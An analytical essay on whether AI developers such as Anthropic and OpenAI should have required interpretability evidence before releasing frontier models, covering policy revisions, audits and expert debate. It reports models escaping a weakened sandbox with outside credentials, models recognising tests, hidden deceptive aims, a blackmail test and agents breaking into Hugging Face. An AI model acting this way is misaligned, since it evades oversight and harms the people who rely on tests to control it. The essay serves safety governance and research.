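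Amodei's forecast about capability has held up better. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2, a model it released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. One was a calculation that physicists had abandoned in 2003 as too laborious, and the model completed it largely on its own. Anthropic chose to publicise these successes, and two solved problems fall far short of the "country of geniuses" in Amodei's forecast. But he said only that such systems could exist by 2026 or 2027, and nothing in the record makes that look unreasonable.

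Amodei also thought that formal examinations of models' internals would probably be a key part of testing and releasing ASL-4 models. This forecast is now hard to score because Anthropic may never call a model ASL-4. Version 3 of its policy bases recommendations on arguments that models are safe instead of on AI Safety Levels. In substance, the forecast is about half right, since Anthropic regularly examines the internals of its most capable models but has not set a formal standard for what the examinations must find.

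If the tools arrive late, developers could in principle wait for them. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Even the whole lead would not cover a delay of three years or more. He was also sceptical that companies would slow down voluntarily.

Anthropic has since delayed pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Pre-training is usually the first stage of building a model. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and raise its alignment standards first, and it might extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory. Six weeks may be enough to finish safeguards that are nearly ready, but it adds little time to a research programme that takes years.

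### Why the lag is hard to measure

Saying that understanding is a year behind capability requires knowing when each reached a comparable point. Capability has scales. Anthropic's first policy used effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods. The company had to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold safety margin so that training could continue during the tests. These scales are imperfect, and in October 2024 Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. But a developer can usually tell which of two models is more capable at a given task. On a test of 1,829 published software flaws, for example, Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. No comparable test could show which of the two models Anthropic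 understands better.

The thresholds also change. Anthropic clarified its automated-research threshold in April 2026 and revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. Such a revision can change when a model crosses a threshold, even if the model stays the same.

The share of a model's features that researchers have identified is an unreliable measure of understanding. For Claude 3 Sonnet, that share was about 3% at most by Amodei's figures, but the total number of concepts is a guess, and the number found depends on how large an autoencoder researchers choose to train. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.5 had only about three million features, against more than 30 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. By this measure, understanding fell by a factor of ten or more between the two models, although Anthropic was making much more practical use of interpretability by then.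 Counting features also gives one for a musical genre the same weight as one for concealing a plan.

Success in audits is more relevant to safety decisions because it measures whether researchers can find a problem, and it has a natural unit, the share of hidden flaws found. However, the published audits used different models, flaws and investigators, so their success rates do not form a trend. To measure a trend, researchers would have to plant comparable flaws in each new generation of models and compare auditors who have interpretability tools with auditors who don't. Even then, the trend for planted flaws might not match the trend for natural ones.

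Progress is much easier to measure when success is clearly defined, as another goal on Anthropic's roadmap illustrates. The company wanted its internal search for jailbreaks to match or beat the combined findings of its bug bounty participants. It tested an automated system on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, and Anthropic announced success ahead of schedule. The interpretability goal had no such test, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how close Anthropic came.

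Anthropic's system cards now regularly include internal evidence, but its weight in the overall argument is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its claim that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely on four supporting claims. One relies on the alignment assessment, of which interpretability is only a part. The others rely on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, and the way Anthropic trained the models in question. A good test of the internal evidence's weight would be to remove it and see whether the decision changed, but there is little sign that removing it would have changed any release so far.

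The need for internal evidence is growing along with its use, so greater use does not necessarily mean that understanding is catching up. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. The models may have become better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both. Anthropic says the suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it lists interpretability among the other evidence it uses.

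Perhaps the most informative measure is how long after a model's release researchers keep making important discoveries about it. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 after an extensive audit. Ten months later, in July 2026, the Jacobian lens provided new evidence about why the model had not attempted blackmail in tests. By then, Anthropic had released several models that were more capable. This measure is also imperfect, since researchers may return to an old model because it is convenient. But it can be compared directly with the pace of releases, and it fits Anthropic's warning that interpretability work may take longer than the time available before a release.

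### Why there was no requirement

The dates suggest that unready tools only partly explain the lack of interpretability requirements. The explanation fits best for hidden aims. Anthropic conceded in its first policy, in 2023, that affirmative evidence of safety was generally not possible. In March 2025, two months before Opus 4, auditors were still trying their methods on a single planted objective. But if unready tools were the only reason, the rules should have become stricter as the tools improved. Anthropic did adopt a plan in February 2026, after the Sonnet 4.5 audit, but it retired the more detailed goal in October, three months after the Jacobian lens appeared. The explanation is weaker still for misuse. Google DeepMind's probe detected harmful prompts almost perfectly in March 2025, yet the ASL-3 standard did not require such a filter in May.

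For Opus 4, the focus on misuse explains the timing better. In the first version of its policy, 20 months before the release, Anthropic mentioned interpretability for ASL-4 but not for ASL-3, so the omission did not begin with a late change of mind. The next two crossings, by ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, also concerned abilities that people could misuse. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues still wrote that Anthropic's policy had come into force mainly over concerns about human misuse.

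This explanation does not cover the thresholds for AI research, which Anthropic connected with misaligned goals. It also does not fully cover GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's safeguards for that model had to prevent unauthorised actions by the model itself.

A more critical explanation is that Anthropic made its requirements more flexible as its models approached them. Several dates fit this explanation. In October 2024, seven months before Opus 4, the company concluded from its first year that its policies needed "more flexibility" and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance. On 10 February 2026 it said that AI R&D-4, the threshold that required an affirmative case, was becoming harder to rule out, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

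In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks that almost no meaningful commitments about releases remain. He writes that under the new policy Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but also decides what counts as a good argument.

The closest coincidence of dates is the security change of 14 May 2025, eight days before Opus 4. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 611 days between the first version and the release. If the dates of the revisions had been random, the probability that at least one fell in the last eight days would have been

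1 − (1 − 8/611)³ ≈ 4%

so the timing was probably no accident. But that does not show that Anthropic weakened the rule to get the model out. Preparing to apply a standard for the first time can reveal problems in its wording, in which case the coming release would have prompted an honest correction. The calculation also exaggerates the surprise somewhat, because it uses a window chosen after the dates were known. And this change concerned theft by insiders. Before Opus 4, Anthropic had no binding interpretability requirement to weaken. Greater flexibility may explain why the guess of 2023 never became a rule, but it cannot explain why ASL-3 lacked one from the beginning.

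Precautionary activation may also have made the first crossings appear earlier than they were. Anthropic never determined that Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold. The section of its roadmap dated 22 February 2026, exactly nine months after Opus 4's release, describes its most powerful models as having the relevant ability. Counting from that date, the plan that mentions interpretability came two days after the crossing instead of nine months. The true crossing may have happened at any time between the two dates, or even slightly before Opus 4's release, so Anthropic's lag could be much shorter than the timeline suggests.

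However, this explanation affects only the length of the lag. OpenAI firmly judged in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it did not require an explanation of how that model worked internally either. By then, researchers had had 16 months since Opus 4 to improve their tools.

These explanations are compatible, and several predict the same order of events. Separating them would require cases where one factor changed while the others stayed much the same. Comparing companies helps a little. OpenAI also released High and Critical models without an interpretability requirement, and changes to Anthropic's policy can't explain that. The shared factors, immature tools and thresholds written mainly for misuse, are therefore more likely to have mattered across the industry.

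OpenAI's monitoring rule is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Probes had worked well in research since at least March 2025, but the company made activation classifiers a condition of some training and testing only after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A usable tool evidently wasn't enough to produce a requirement, and the incident probably mattered. Even here the cause is uncertain, because OpenAI was also preparing at the time for a model that might be Critical.

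## Arguments over whether interpretability should have been required

Developers may have been right to leave interpretability out of their rules, even if their reasons were poor. Whether they were right depends largely on the kind of requirement and the threshold it would apply to. A strong objection to a fixed standard for release may be a weak objection to a duty to disclose. Similarly, an objection may hold at a weapons threshold but not where the danger comes from the model's own aims.

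### Testing misuse safeguards from outside

The case against requiring interpretability is strongest at a biological weapons threshold, because a novice who wants a model's help with a pathogen must send prompts and receive answers. A developer can filter both, pay people to attack the filters, and measure how often the attacks succeed. Anthropic followed this reasoning in protecting Claude Opus 4. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company became more robust to jailbreaks than it would have been without something like its old policy. He works for Anthropic, but he is frank about where the old policy failed.

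The best reply is Amodei's argument that opacity forces developers to find jailbreaks by trial and prevents them from listing what a model knows. They therefore write filters for dangers people have already thought of. The Federation of American Scientists policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests another use for interpretability. Researchers can already make a model "unlearn" hazardous material, but this tends to damage its other abilities. A better understanding of how models store facts might reduce the damage.

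This reply shows what understanding would add, but not that filters are inadequate without it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers only has to keep successful attacks rare, brief and not very useful. The argument from outside testing is much weaker when other people hold the weights. Amodei notes that anyone can strip the guardrails from an open-weight model, and a thief could do the same to a stolen one. What the model can do then matters more than how well its filters work, but a developer can still estimate its capabilities by testing a version without safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

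Anthropic's failure to rule out the weapons threshold was only partly a result of not understanding the model. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months after the company activated ASL-3, and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The main unknown was what people could achieve with the model's help, which nobody can read from activations. Evidence from the model's internals might at most have helped to show whether it was hiding an ability.

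The disagreement about misuse is mostly factual. It depends on how often determined attackers get past the filters and how much they gain when they do. Developers can study both questions without interpretability.

### Tools too immature to mandate

Amodei opposes mandatory examinations because the methods are too new for a law to specify. A similar view came up in 2025, when the European Union was drafting a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* (2025), Katalina Hernandez urged researchers to tell the EU which interpretability audits should count as reducing systemic risk. She later pointed out that the third draft did not mention interpretability.

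A commenter who posts as Ariel_ replied that the Code specifies outcomes, so it could not prescribe interpretability. He thought it probably shouldn't anyway, because the techniques were not yet good enough. He was not speaking for the EU, but he says in *All of Ariel_'s Comments + Replies* that his organisation supported the Code and that an earlier project of his became the AI Standards Lab. Gil, a co-founder of that lab, describes the lab as a key contributor to the final text. Hernandez conceded that even a duty to disclose interpretability methods would not be very useful in such a code for now.

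Rules about outcomes work well when someone can observe the outcome. A regulator can set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks and leave the developer to decide how to meet it. But before harm occurs, nobody can directly observe that a model has no hidden aim. A regulator writing a rule about hidden aims therefore has to specify what evidence will count, and leaving out evidence from the model's internals is also a choice about method.

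The immaturity of interpretability is a good objection to a set standard but does little to weaken the case for disclosure, which Amodei supports. He thinks that if companies had to publish how they use interpretability before release, they could learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. Anthropic suggested broadly similar transparency rules for California. FAS agrees that disclosure could help, but doubts that it would be enough to rank developers' efforts and thinks standard metrics may be premature. It also recommends that federal agencies favour more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, and count a lack of understanding as part of the cost. This would reward interpretability without banning anything, but agencies would also need a ranking of systems by interpretability, and none exists yet.

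A requirement might also improve the tools, which the objection treats as fixed. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks. By analogy, a 2023 requirement to examine models' internals might have produced better methods by 2025. However, Karnofsky also concludes from the same experience that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and he thinks the standards the old policy implied for its higher thresholds were not close to achievable. By that test, Anthropic could reasonably have required an examination of Opus 4, but not a finding that the model had no hidden aims.

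### One layer among several

Many people who favour interpretability argue that a deceptive model can tell its developers what they want to hear, but that faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, used to believe interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he calls the argument "an isolated demand for rigor", because it treats the flaws of behavioural tests as fatal and overlooks equally basic flaws in interpretability. Superposition makes models hard to read, every current tool introduces errors, and a researcher who finds no circuit for deception can't be sure there isn't one.

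Nanda's essay originally argued against the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable path, but he later added a correction saying that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim. The two disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, since both want interpretability alongside other methods. However, Amodei expects interpretability to become dependable, and Nanda does not.

One commenter proposed a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that, as far as he knew, no existing explanation captured more than roughly 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed.

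The main argument for requiring interpretability is that behavioural tests are less reliable when models recognise them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Nanda accepts this but thinks testers can do a good deal about it. They could edit a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it is not being tested. They could also question many copies that can't coordinate and look for inconsistencies, or set up honeypots.

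A commenter doubted that the success of such methods in research would carry over to commercial models. Companies put far more effort into polishing their models' outputs than researchers do with experimental models. The outputs of commercial models may therefore be less trustworthy, which would make internal evidence relatively more valuable. This is a fair criticism of *AuditBench*, where the best tools were behavioural. Nanda agreed in principle, and said he had tried to choose methods that could still work despite this polishing.

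How much an internal check adds depends on whether it fails in different cases from the other checks. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of hidden flaws and an internal scan misses 70%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss

0.3 × 0.7 = 21%

of flaws. If the scan catches only flaws that the behavioural tests would have caught anyway, the combined figure stays at 30%. Even a weak scan can be worth having in the first case, and a much better one could be worthless in the second.

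Combining several safety checks may not be enough for high reliability, which Nanda tentatively defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If each check independently missed 30% of cases, it would take six to reach that figure (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.07%). But a model capable enough to deliberately evade one check would probably also be better at evading the others, so the misses would not be independent.

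Nanda's later statements are consistent with the essay. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he finds simple and boring but effective. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as no longer expecting interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. Wiblin, the host, summarised Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

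His team then changed its research to match. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from trying to reverse-engineer models fully to working on problems where researchers can measure progress. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he drew on Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The audit also counts against an older, more sweeping criticism in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which argues that whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. Anthropic's researchers could not have learned as much about what Sonnet 4.5 recognised but never put into words if they had only read its answers.

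Nanda's essay gives good reasons not to accept a clean scan as proof of safety, but a rule could still require an examination of a model's internals as one of several kinds of evidence. A commenter who works on controlling untrusted models was somewhat sceptical that non-behavioural methods could convince other people that a model is deceptive, which is a more awkward problem for regulators. If he is right, even sound internal evidence of deception might not be enough to stop a release over a company's objections.

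### Training models to pass

If release depends on an interpretability test, a developer has a reason to train models to pass it. Amodei compares interpretability to a held-out test set in machine learning, the data researchers keep out of training so they can check what a model has learned. Training directly on the test's output would destroy its independence. He also warns developers not to consult the test too often while building a model, because each change they make in response passes a little information about the test into training.

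A developer could cause this problem without meaning to. Suppose a scan detects a flaw 75% of the time. The developer adjusts the training after each alarm and scans again, but the adjustments never remove the flaw. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five scans comes back clean is

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

and the developer would then release a flawed model with a clean result. The model has not learned to hide anything. The developer has simply kept going until the scan missed.

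Anthropic has already let internal findings influence later training indirectly, when it dropped some scenarios from the training of Opus 4.5 after auditing Sonnet 4.5. That is a sensible use of the findings, since interpretability would seem to have little purpose if developers could never act on it. But by Amodei's reasoning, repeated changes of this kind would slowly make the audits less independent.

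The same pressure affects behavioural tests, so it is a reason to design a requirement carefully, not a reason to prefer those tests. An outside body could keep part of the test secret and limit the number of attempts, and developers could report every scan, including the failures. Requiring only disclosure creates less pressure, since a developer can report a bad result and still release the model. Experiments could show whether training would defeat a particular tool.

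### The cost of going first

Anthropic argues against strict unilateral rules because a careful developer that stops may hand the lead to careless ones. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

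The argument assumes that the requirement would cause a long delay, that competitors would not follow, and that a careful developer does more good at the frontier than it does harm by adding to the race. Karnofsky defends the first assumption for the old policy's higher thresholds, where he saw no plausible way to meet the implied security standards in time without pausing, potentially for years. Requiring models to pass a test for hidden aims could cause a similar delay, but requiring disclosure, or an examination of the kind Anthropic now carries out routinely, would not. Developers have also accepted short delays, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

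Critics object mostly to the second premise. Mowshowitz thinks that by endorsing the logic of a race, Anthropic weakens other companies' willingness to make sacrifices. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI agree with Anthropic that the collective problem is real, but they think that dropping the promise to pause makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act, while a report admitting high risk is unlikely to do so. They also argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, because a law would bind its competitors too.

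Williams and Freund nonetheless prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. The old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change was better, though he still regards it as a broken promise. For the opposing view, he quotes the researcher davidad, who thinks that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that racing had become safer by 2026.

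Burdensome rules can also bias a developer's judgement about whether they apply. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's concern that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. A demanding interpretability requirement at the same threshold would have increased that incentive. Lawmakers could avoid this by using a trigger that leaves less to the developer's judgement. Under the AI Act, for instance, stricter duties begin at 10²⁵ operations of training computation. Computation is a crude measure of danger, as Hernandez notes, but it is harder for a company to dispute that a model has crossed this kind of threshold.

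Voluntary practice may also make such a law more likely. Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require what developers already do than what nobody has tried. If so, Anthropic's audits could do more to bring about a future requirement than its pause commitment did. No developer has set a stricter example on interpretability, so no one can yet say whether competitors would have followed one.

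### Medicines and other technologies

One could argue that AI developers, like drug makers, should have to show good results but not a full explanation of them. Doctors used lithium, paracetamol and general anaesthetics for decades without fully understanding how they work. Drug regulators ask for evidence that a medicine is safe and effective, and a known mechanism helps but is not a condition of approval.

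The comparison holds fairly well for misuse filters, which developers can test on large samples. A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A million clean test conversations would be compatible with three failures per million, or 3,000 in a billion real conversations. That rate might be tolerable if an attacker needs dozens of successes to learn anything useful, but not if each failure were an act of sabotage by a capable model.

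The comparison fails more seriously when the model can tell that it is in a trial. Drug trials control for patients' expectations by not telling them whether they have received the medicine or a placebo. The drug itself acts the same way whether or not it is being observed, but a language model may not, and testers have no sure way to blind it. When Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, it was in effect trying to blind the model, and it needed interpretability to do so.

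Medicines also harm patients one at a time and can be withdrawn by regulators, whereas copies of a single model may fail in the same way in many places at once, and nobody can recall stolen weights. A drug stays the same for decades, but developers replace their models every few months, so people can learn only a limited amount about a new model from long experience with the previous one.

Amodei calls the lack of understanding of AI essentially unprecedented in technology. This seems somewhat too strong, because some medicines are used without a full understanding of how they work, although their makers know their chemical structure. His own examples of things people understand only in principle, such as economies, snowflakes and human brains, are mostly not engineered products. He also mentions that the law requires mortgage lending decisions to be explainable, which keeps opaque models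 out of that work. A lender therefore has to explain a refused loan, while the developer of a model near a weapons threshold need not explain the model. The lending rule serves a different purpose from an interpretability requirement, since it helps borrowers contest decisions, but it shows that legislators sometimes demand reasons as well as good results.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

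Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Karnofsky and his colleagues had once imagined a single line at which a model's danger would become clear enough to justify strong action. There was no such line with Opus 4, because Anthropic could show neither that its risk was low nor that it was high. Whether to release a model in that position depends on whether developers must prove it safe or critics must prove it dangerous. More evidence could remove the uncertainty about risk, but it wouldn't settle who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime.

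Karnofsky says he wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", because he thinks heavy burdens with small benefits lead to a backlash. On that view, the case for requiring interpretability depends on how much it reduces risk compared with the same effort spent on better filters or security. Others reject this weighing when the possible harm is large enough. Mowshowitz finds the ethical case against imposing a material risk of extinction on the planet reasonably strong, whatever a company's competitors are doing.

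Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, goes further and thinks Anthropic should stop scaling its models and work on advocating a pause. He doesn't think the old policy was a good reason to do so, and he doesn't make interpretability the condition for starting again. An interpretability requirement that applied only at release would come too late for him, because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company that trains it.

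Nanda sees three options for systems far beyond human ability. Developers could decline to build them, rely on less advanced AI systems to find better safeguards first, or release them without fully reliable safeguards and accept the risk. How likely the second option is to work is a factual question, but the third raises the moral question of whether anyone is entitled to take that risk on behalf of everyone else.

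Amodei doubts that companies would slow down voluntarily, but he thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might just make it possible, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. This is a problem for anyone who wants proof of danger before requiring interpretability, because developers may need interpretability to find that proof.
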